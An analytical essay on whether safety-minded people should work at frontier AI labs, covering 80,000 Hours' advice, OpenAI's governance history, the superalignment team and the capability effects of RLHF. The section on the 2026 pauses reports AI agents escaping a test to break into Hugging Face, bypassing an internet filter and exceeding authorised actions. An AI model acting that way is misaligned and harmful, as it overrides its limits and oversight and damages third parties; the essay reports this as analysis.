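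Expert 6 thought the label "capabilities" was little help in judging whether a project is good or bad, and was most concerned about work on possible bottlenecks to AGI. Their main example was making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, through better architectures, training algorithms or hardware, or lower-precision arithmetic. Such an advance probably does less harm if others are about to make it anyway, or if it depends so heavily on current hardware that nobody can build on it.

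It can also do harm indirectly, by persuading others to spend more on large models. But some capabilities research makes new alignment experiments possible, and some makes models more useful without giving them a better understanding of the world. On balance, Expert 6 thought that publishing work on bottlenecks was probably harmful, though not obviously so, and gave advice by type of project:

- Avoid work on AGI bottlenecks unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful precautions, even if it would be good for your career.
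- If a project aims at alignment but also affects a bottleneck, discuss it with others first. Most such projects should probably go ahead.
- Worry less about work that has little to do with AGI, such as machine-learning theory or applying existing methods to a practical problem. Most academic machine learning does not affect the bottlenecks.
- Students should choose the project they will learn most from, since very few student projects end up mattering.

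Experts 1 and 6 would disagree about whether a graduate should accept a job at OpenAI making large training runs more efficient. The job would be excellent career training. Expert 1's argument would favour accepting it for that reason, and Expert 1 thought the argument held on a wide range of views, including some on which capabilities work is quite harmful. Expert 6 did not consider career training a sufficient reason, and would advise against the job unless it had some benefit for alignment or came with careful precautions.

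### The review of June 2023

80,000 Hours used the answers in its June 2023 review of jobs at leading labs, published after ChatGPT had made such jobs well known. Its recommendation was "it's complicated". According to the review, working at a lab might be the highest-impact option for some readers, but others might do serious harm there.

80,000 Hours now regarded advancing capabilities as probably harmful overall, but it still thought the biggest effect of a lab job for someone early in their career was career capital, because beginners were unlikely to have much impact of any kind. It suggested comparing a lab with other ways of learning, such as a PhD for aspiring technical safety researchers. It was unsure whether taking a job that causes serious harm is morally wrong even when the job does more good than harm overall, but guessed that recommending such roles was sometimes right.

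The survey clearly influenced the review. In it, 80,000 Hours advised readers to avoid jobs that make it cheaper to train very large models unless they felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good, and the review's list of examples follows Expert 6 almost word for word. 80,000 Hours also thought that jobs in marketing, commercialisation and fundraising were somewhat likely to do harm, much as Expert 1 had said of fundraising and hype. It advised applicants to have enough savings to live on for six to twelve months, talk to other people before accepting, and stay ready to leave. It thought people who are unusually sensitive to social pressure should probably not apply.

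80,000 Hours was much less specific about which lab to join. It said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and that people who knew them well disagreed about which was best. A reader pointed out that the choice of lab was an important part of the decision and asked for more help with it. 80,000 Hours replied that it did not have a confident view. Without one, it is hard to follow the advice to avoid certain jobs unless the lab is a force for good.

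### The job board and the revision of 2024

80,000 Hours listed openings at AI labs, including some outside safety, on its job board, which reaches people who may never read a long review. It explained in early 2024 that such a job could be the best next step for some readers. One critic complained about the listings by email in May 2023 and again publicly in February 2024. According to the critic, staff removed one listing each time and otherwise pointed to the articles on the website.

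The criticism grew much stronger after the spring of 2024, when several senior members of OpenAI's safety staff resigned and it emerged that the company had put financial pressure on departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. In July a LessWrong poster called on 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. The poster did not object to articles that set out the arguments for and against working at a lab. The poster thought some people might still do good at OpenAI, but only if they understood the company well and could keep their own judgement there, and that a job board was a bad way to find them. The poster admitted that the case for removing computer-security jobs was weaker, since it is good for OpenAI to protect its models whatever else it does.

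The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's willingness to put safety first. The board now listed only OpenAI jobs directly concerned with safety or computer security, a small share of the company's openings. He refused to remove those because he still expected them to offer a chance to do important work. He also said that listing a job was not meant to endorse the employer.

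Many who replied to him thought readers would take it as one anyway. One compared the listings to an advertisement for an environmental manager at BP, who might do useful work cleaning up spills while also making the company look better and helping it carry on. Others asked for at least a warning beside each OpenAI job. A warning would have met part of the objection with little effort, since someone scrolling through vacancies can't be expected to know how the company treats the people it hires. It would not have satisfied those who thought OpenAI's safety jobs did no good.

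80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise its review and published the new version that August. The recommendation was still "it's complicated", but much of the reasoning had changed. The organisation now thought the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably sped up progress towards dangerous systems. It advised against jobs in capabilities research, product, sales, communications, operations and human resources unless the applicant greatly trusted the company's leaders. It recommended jobs in safety research, some kinds of governance work, computer security and the design of safety policies. It now saw a chance to influence the company's culture as a bonus rather than a big reason to join.

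The replaceability argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, had also become much weaker. A job offer is some evidence that the company expects the person to do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more good applicant probably means that more of the work gets done. If the work is harmful, a better employee does more harm. This is a good reply to people who expect to be excellent at the job, who are also the most likely to get an offer.

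The organisation had also grown wary of the plan to learn at a frontier AI company first. It did not reject the plan outright, because many worthwhile careers involve some harm, but it recommended trying hard to get the same skills elsewhere. Readers could work for companies that build AI products without advancing the most capable models, or do ordinary software engineering. A guest on its podcast had gone further that year and called it indefensible to build frontier AI for career capital. He estimated that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people were directly advancing the frontier, which left plenty of other places to learn.

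80,000 Hours had an awkward connection to Anthropic, which it disclosed in a footnote. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky was by then married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no sign that this affected the advice, and 80,000 Hours openly criticised OpenAI. But readers who wanted a neutral opinion of Anthropic had reason to consult another source as well.

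In January 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed its pages on DeepMind and Anthropic under the heading "Top-recommended organisations". This is weak evidence of what its advisers would tell an applicant today, since the heading also covers the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The anonymous survey, which eleven experts answered before GPT-4, was still on its website in July 2026.

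## Whether safety staff changed what the labs did

Many people had joined labs expecting to influence their culture before 80,000 Hours played down that influence in 2024. OpenAI offers the best test of whether they had any, because its staff have argued and resigned in public and leaked memos. DeepMind had safety researchers throughout those years too, but outsiders have seen far less of its internal arguments.

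### Why influence is hard to measure

Any claim that safety staff changed a decision at OpenAI depends on what the company would have decided without them, which nobody can observe. Leaders also often have other reasons to be cautious, such as legal advice, customers' concerns or the company's reputation.

The public evidence is also skewed. When an engineer privately talks a manager out of a reckless training run, there is no public record, and the company doesn't want to announce that it nearly started one. Failures are easier to see because disappointed people resign and talk to journalists. This makes staff look less influential than they were. But companies also like to announce concessions that require little of them, which makes staff look more influential.

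The people giving these accounts also have interests of their own. Employees depend on the company for their salaries and shares, while people who left have reason to defend that decision, and some of them now run competitors.

A cautious decision is good evidence that safety staff influenced a lab only if the lab probably would not have made it without them. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a lab's safety staff have real influence or none. If the lab publishes some reassuring principles, which it would do 90% of the time with influential staff and 70% of the time without them, the chance that the staff have influence rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. If the lab instead gives up a valuable product, which it would do 30% of the time with influential staff and 5% without them, the chance rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or 86%. These percentages are invented, but they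 illustrate why it is useful to look for decisions in which a lab gave up something valuable.

### The Charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow, in April 2018. The Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. People who feared a race wanted this kind of promise, because a lab that expects help from its closest competitor can stop and check its work.

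OpenAI also wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. This brought it closer to the view of Open Philanthropy, which by then had a seat on OpenAI's board.

It is harder to say who brought these changes about. OpenAI credited feedback from many people inside and outside the company. One anonymous summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, says that Dario Amodei, who led the safety team, helped draft the Charter, including the promise to assist a rival. If that is right, a safety researcher helped get a radical demand into company policy within two years of arriving.

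In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The promise reassured recruits and critics straight away, but it required nothing of OpenAI at the time because no lab was close to AGI. Only OpenAI would decide which rival counted as value-aligned and how close it was. The Charter also said that safety and security concerns would probably lead OpenAI to publish less, but secrecy suits any company that hopes to sell its research. The Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

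OpenAI continued to cite the promise as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of what the company stood for. Euronews (2026) reported that the new statement left out the commitment to step aside for a safer project. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition for stepping aside, although Anthropic would have been an obvious candidate.

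### The 2019 restructuring and the Microsoft deal

OpenAI created a capped-profit company in March 2019 mostly because it needed money. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, the founders and Elon Musk had agreed in 2017 that the next step was a for-profit structure. The talks ended when the founders refused to give Musk full control, and he left, telling them they would fail unless they raised billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote this account to defend itself in a lawsuit against Musk, but nobody disputes that it needed more computing power than it could pay for.

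Safety-minded staff could still have influenced the terms, such as the profit cap and the nonprofit's control. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022) quoted the paperwork that all investors signed, which put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI later justified the cap on safety grounds, arguing that a company that can't keep unlimited profits has less reason to release something catastrophically dangerous. But the founders had other reasons to keep these limits. They had recruited people to a nonprofit less than four years earlier, and it would have been awkward to explain to them why it was becoming an ordinary company.

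Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the Microsoft deal that followed in a New Yorker account quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. They report that Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the Charter's promise to assist a rival at the top. Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was about to close, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

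Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, and the Charter never mentions merging, so OpenAI could have stopped competing and helped a rival in other ways despite the veto. The story still illustrates how influence can fail even after leadership has agreed. Amodei had a senior position, chose one thing to fight for, and got his chief executive's agreement, but the wording of a contract then undid much of what he had won because a company with a billion dollars to invest wanted something else.

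The deal also included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that it would license its earlier technologies because building a product "would mean changing our focus". The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, one day after Altman's new principles came out.

OpenAI dismantled much of the rest in 2025, when it turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit still controls the company and owns shares in it. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* reports that, before the change, critics such as the group Not for Private Gain expected the plan to remove five of six key safeguards, including the profit cap. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that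 OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission. The 2019 limits therefore lasted about six years, long enough to have mattered if AGI had arrived early.

### The departures of 2020 and 2021

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and others left around the same time to found Anthropic. They had the seniority that junior recruits hope to reach. If a vice president of research decides he can do more for safety by starting again elsewhere, that is a bad sign for anyone below him trying to change the lab from inside.

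They may have had other motives. Amodei's notes describe a series of tense encounters with Altman, and someone who has lost trust in a colleague may leave regardless of the company's policies. He had also led much of the capabilities research and may have wanted to run a lab. But a former OpenAI researcher wrote in 2022 that "plenty of safety-focused folk" had pushed back on decisions that sped up AI, and that this had contributed to many of the departures, though not directly to the researcher's own. On this account, safety staff argued against some of the decisions they cared about most but failed to change them.

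Their exit is also the best available evidence of what OpenAI did without part of its safety staff. Olah had led its interpretability research, and most of that research stopped after he left, according to Hilton. Several members of his team stayed, but most of them moved to other work. OpenAI had apparently been doing interpretability largely because Olah was there to lead it, so he did change what the lab worked on, but mostly only while he worked there.

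Alignment research, by contrast, continued at OpenAI after the split. The Reflection team, the main alignment group apart from interpretability, had seven members at the time of the split. In August 2022, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic, and OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers. The early safety staff's influence seems to have lasted after they left, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep this kind of research, since RLHF made its models more useful to customers.

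### Hilton's account from inside OpenAI

In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, published the fullest insider description from the period. He wrote that researchers made up around half the organisation, with roughly 100 working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Alignment researchers were therefore about a tenth of all staff, up from three or four of 55 people in 2017.

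The number depends on what counts as alignment work. Hilton included WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to search the web and answer questions. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought that WebGPT and InstructGPT were mostly capabilities research and estimated the safety effort as equivalent to about ten full-time people.

Hilton thought that only a minority of employees would name existential risk from AI as their top reason for joining, while considerably more would name some kind of risk reduction or another of the Charter's principles. Concern about existential risk was more common among safety staff, and some employees had come to care about it after they joined. He based this on his impressions rather than a survey. If he was right, worried employees could persuade their colleagues, but they were still a minority.

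Hilton also believed that OpenAI's leaders understood and agreed with the basic case for concern, although they considered other things too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had started to spend half his time on safety. A governance team advised the leaders on how to avoid existential risk, and the leaders had urged employees at several company meetings to learn about alignment. Hilton thought the leaders differed from their critics mainly in their predictions. They thought AI was more likely to improve gradually, were more hopeful about solving alignment by experimenting on capable models, and worried more about malicious people building AGI first. He expected them to change their minds if the evidence was clear enough.

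He observed that the leaders controlled staffing and resources, while researchers largely chose their own research directions. A safety researcher could therefore decide what the safety team studied but had much less say over how many people and chips it got.

Hilton wanted OpenAI to do more alignment research, and guessed that, if he had to choose, he would slow its capabilities work rather than speed it up. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, so an employee could evidently disagree with the company's priorities in public, at least politely. But because they had reviewed it, readers also had reason to wonder what he had left out.

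Many of the critics who replied to Hilton thought he had corrected mistakes that hardly anybody made. They already knew OpenAI was aware of the danger of a race, but complained that it made the race worse anyway. One commenter wrote a parody about the tobacco company Philip Morris, most of whose employees had likewise not joined to reduce the harm from smoking. Another objected to the statement that none of the Reflection team had gone to Anthropic. It was literally true, but it left out people in engineering and other jobs who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and then fell out with its leaders. Hilton added a note that the fact did not give a complete picture.

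John Wentworth argued against the idea that evidence would change the leaders' minds. He said a dangerous system may look fine in early tests, and training on human approval can teach it to hide its faults, so clear evidence could come too late. Hilton replied that the leaders knew most of these arguments and had reached different conclusions. Someone else had heard that a very senior person at OpenAI needed an explanation of how a system may learn a different goal from the one its designers trained it towards. According to a reply, this person now accepted the problem and was concerned about it, "or says he's concerned". That could be a small success for persuasion, though it is hard to confirm from outside.

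The argument over WebGPT produced better evidence. Habryka thought that giving a language model a browser and training it with reinforcement learning was about the worst direction AI research could take. A safety researcher who had taken part in informal discussions of the project said that the participants had considered the danger and found the arguments that it was serious weak. The researcher believed that the team would have listened to a strong argument, and that the project would then probably not have happened. But Hilton led that team with the aim of making models more truthful, and the same researcher feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things elsewhere despite good arguments against them.

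Hilton's later comments also show how much a witness's situation can affect what he says. In December 2023, after leaving OpenAI, he reviewed his post and mainly regretted bringing up the split with Anthropic. At the time he was bound by an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which he had signed to keep his shares, as he revealed in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. In March 2026 he added that many of his claims no longer held and that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". The company had changed by then, but he was also freer to criticise it.

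### The board fires Altman

Holden Karnofsky gave up Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, a power its safety staff did not have.

In the autumn of 2023 they used this power. According to Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), Sutskever sent secret memos to three other directors. The four had been discussing for weeks whether Altman and Greg Brockman, his second-in-command, were fit to run the company. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by Sutskever and Amodei, which the New Yorker's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In November the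 board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Altman was back within days, after what Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, calls a staff revolt. By then Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman, including Toner, lost their seats. Olson wrote in 2026 that the new board was putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors, and that another dramatic dismissal was unlikely.

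The board had fired Altman because it doubted his honesty, not because of a particular safety decision. A board with no interest in AI risk might have done the same. But the complaint did bear on safety, since directors who are supposed to stop a dangerous project need accurate information about it.

The directors won the vote to remove Altman but lacked the support to keep him out. They explained themselves badly to the staff, and a better-prepared board might have survived. But nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the nonprofit's control of the company would have meant little without engineers. Defenders of junior lab jobs had hoped that many employees acting together could change a leader's decision. OpenAI's employees did this, but they did it to bring Altman back. Many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company staying intact.

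### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the board fired Altman, OpenAI announced a superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over those four years, which was its most specific promise to its safety staff.

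OpenAI did not fulfil its commitment to the team, and its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work whom Fortune (2024) interviewed. jeanne-s, a critic of OpenAI's policy proposals, cites The New Yorker's figure that the team received between 1% and 2%, on ageing hardware.

OpenAI disputed that it had promised the chips to this team. It told US senators in 2024 that the 20% had always covered safety work across the whole company over several years, and that it still upheld the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since in it OpenAI called the team its main bet but also expected many other teams to contribute. But most people understood the promise as one to the team, and OpenAI did not correct them.

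The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was buying chips fast. If its computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. OpenAI could even have met the literal terms by providing all of it in the last year, which would have done little for researchers who needed chips for experiments in 2023.

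Sutskever and Leike had enough influence to get OpenAI to publicly promise a specific amount of computing power, which no safety team there had managed before. OpenAI's leaders may have agreed partly because the announcement would attract researchers and good publicity. When chips were scarce and other teams wanted them for products, the leaders gave the safety team much less than it had expected. As in Hilton's division of power, the researchers chose the experiments and the leaders decided whether they could run them.

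### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. It was the second time in four years that the company had lost the leaders of its safety research.

Leike's departure is better evidence than Sutskever's about how OpenAI treated safety research. Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive and failed, so he might well have left even if the team had received every chip it asked for. Leike had backed working at labs since 2018, had built up OpenAI's alignment team and had good reason to want the plan to succeed, yet he left and publicly criticised the company for putting products first. A researcher whose project has failed may blame his employer too readily, but OpenAI did refuse requests from the team for chips, which supports his criticism.

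Few others spoke out at the time. Fortune attributed much of the silence to exit agreements like the one Hilton had signed. The number of public complaints from those months is therefore a poor measure of how many people agreed with Leike.

Resigning can also influence a company that fears losing more people, but there is little sign that it did here. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams and kept releasing models. Its safety research did not stop in 2024, because it had other safety groups, some focused on products and others on testing for dangerous abilities. But those groups worked mostly on current systems, and the company had disbanded its only team devoted to the problem that had brought many of these people into the field.

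### The pauses of 2026

Two years later OpenAI stopped training some of its most advanced models, which critics had long doubted any of the labs would do. It stopped after an accident in July 2026, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better result. OpenAI said it had deliberately left some of its usual safeguards off for the test.

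On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters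 (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal safety tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The incidents are the best explanation for the first pause. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have dealt with it quietly. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after finding that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Anthropic was founded by safety-minded people and OpenAI had lost many of its own, yet both companies responded in much the same way. The difference in staff therefore probably mattered less than the incidents.

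Outside pressure explains the August pause less well than the September one, because Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, after the first pause had ended and before the second began. By then OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Few customers want an agent that may break into another company's computers while working for them, so a lab might hold such a model back even if nobody there believed in catastrophic risk.

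The safety staff still mattered. Someone had to trace the July attack, notice that an agent had slipped past a filter in September, and design tests that GPT-6.1 Astra could fail. Without such people, OpenAI's leaders would have had less to react to. Recruits of the 2010s had in mind a greater influence, persuading reluctant leaders to act on problems rather than just finding them. Little is public about what the safety staff recommended in those weeks, or whether the leaders needed persuading.

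Of these decisions, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most promising evidence that safety staff can influence a company from inside. OpenAI held back a finished product because of internal tests, while Anthropic was selling a new model. This would be strong evidence in a quieter year, but in September 2026 OpenAI was under investigation and had two recent incidents to explain, so it might have done the same on its lawyers' advice. The decision will be stronger evidence if OpenAI still withholds the model after public attention has moved on and a competitor has released something similar.

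## Whether safety work sped up AI capabilities

Safety researchers can affect AI without persuading a lab's leaders, because the lab uses what they discover. Some of their discoveries make AI more capable as well as safer. People who wanted AI to advance more slowly worried that these gains in capability did more harm than the safety work did good.

Safety work can speed up capabilities in at least three ways. A safety method can turn an unreliable model into a product that people will pay for. A result can show competitors that something is possible, which is one reason Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted labs to stop publishing. And people who join a lab to work on safety can move to capabilities work, which needs much the same skills.

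Remmelt Ellen, who had complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, used similar arguments against safety jobs in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). Ellen argued that tools for inspecting and aligning models help engineers sell them, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Ellen also argued that managers can order safety staff to do development work they never agreed to do. 80,000 Hours disagreed that such jobs were harmful overall, but neither side estimated how much the jobs had sped up AI. People have come closest to an estimate for RLHF, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.

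### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In a game, the score can serve as one, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well. A person could judge the agent's behaviour instead, but the agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can watch.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second neural network to predict what the person would say. Their method has four steps, which run at the same time:

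1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, and the program cuts short clips of what it does, one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or calls it a tie.
3. The second network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts the person's choices.
4. The agent learns to get high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

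If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first clip is one point ahead, and to 88% if it is two points ahead. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

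The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent that could see the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with the $25 they spent on computing.

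People had to keep judging the agent's behavior throughout training. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally went on forever.

Christiano and colleagues wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) partly because they worried about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's, and they cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger. But they also wrote that teaching systems goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning, and they called their results a step towards practical applications. So they intended the work to advance capabilities too, and said so before critics raised the issue.

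"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) built on an existing idea. It cited a dozen or so earlier papers on learning from human ratings and said its algorithm took the same basic approach as one from 2012. Its main contribution was to make that approach work with deep learning and on much harder tasks. This supports the defence that somebody else would have done it before long.

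### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano had planned from early on to use the method on language models. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano 2023), his defence of the work, describes what followed. A first attempt in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built up a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. A follow-up on summarising text looked nearly ready for use in products, and some of the team later applied the method to the models OpenAI was selling.

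The result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI's alignment team, including Christiano and Leike, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a customer asks. The team hired about 40 contractors to help train it to follow instructions. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

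Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the large model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make models helpful to users than making them 100 times larger.

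InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. When a task required it to use only the information in the request, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. But it generally did what users asked even if that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

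A model that is over 100 times smaller and still gives answers people prefer is clearly also an advance in capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues themselves presented it as a good investment, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers gave it.

OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by the following January.

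### Christiano's defence and the replies

Christiano published his defence that same January. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if someone did. He expected many problems, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But more ambitious methods for dealing with these problems also had to learn from expensive judgements, so he thought researchers should get the simple version working first.

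He did not think RLHF had sped up AI much. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that holding it back would have left people unaware of how capable the models already were, making progress more abrupt when they found out. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not the top ten. He estimated that he contributed a few tenths of a percent of progress in those years, which may have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

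In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic was baffled that he could write this just after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF by then.

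Christiano answered that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and that it ran on a much better model than the original GPT-3. Most people had not noticed how good these models had become. He thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

OpenAI sold two models that allow a rough test of how much RLHF helped. It trained text-davinci-002 on examples, including answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter found the older model's dialogue unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better on the first day. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

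The critic's other example was the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which threatened and insulted users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, training by imitation seemed to produce a chatbot too erratic to sell. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

The InstructGPT paper contains better evidence than either example. Ouyang and colleagues compared their RLHF model with one of the same size trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. Raters preferred the RLHF model about 73% of the time. They might have preferred it only slightly each time, and a company might have narrowed the gap by paying for more and better examples. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation worked nearly as well, and it suggests that Christiano underestimated the commercial value of his own method.

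The two sides differed less once they gave numbers. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this. He estimated that ChatGPT's release shortened the time until AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because they expected more of the extra money to go directly towards AGI. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Half of Christiano's estimate would be a few days to two weeks.

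All of these numbers are guesses, and they leave out the new companies that ChatGPT drew into the competition, which also worried the critic. But the estimates illustrate that even someone who believes RLHF sped up AI by a month or two still has to ask what it achieved for safety in return.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but it limits the credit his team can take as well as the blame. If companies were about to develop RLHF themselves, his team brought forward both the safety benefits and the capability gains by only a short time.

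The head start was also less useful than he had hoped. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the model size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He found this the most convincing argument against the value of the early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied problems that did not need such large models.

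### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Christiano thought that if safety-minded people had done harm, they did so mainly by helping to train large language models in the first place. The best-known example is the work on scaling laws.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that several of the company's future founders developed these scaling laws in 2019, while still at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others published them in January 2020. They had found that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as it grows. If, to use an invented figure, ten times the computing power cut the error by 10%, then 100 times the power would cut it by 19%, and 1,000 times by 27%. A lab can measure the trend cheaply on small models and use it to estimate the gain from a very expensive one, which makes building the larger model much less risky.

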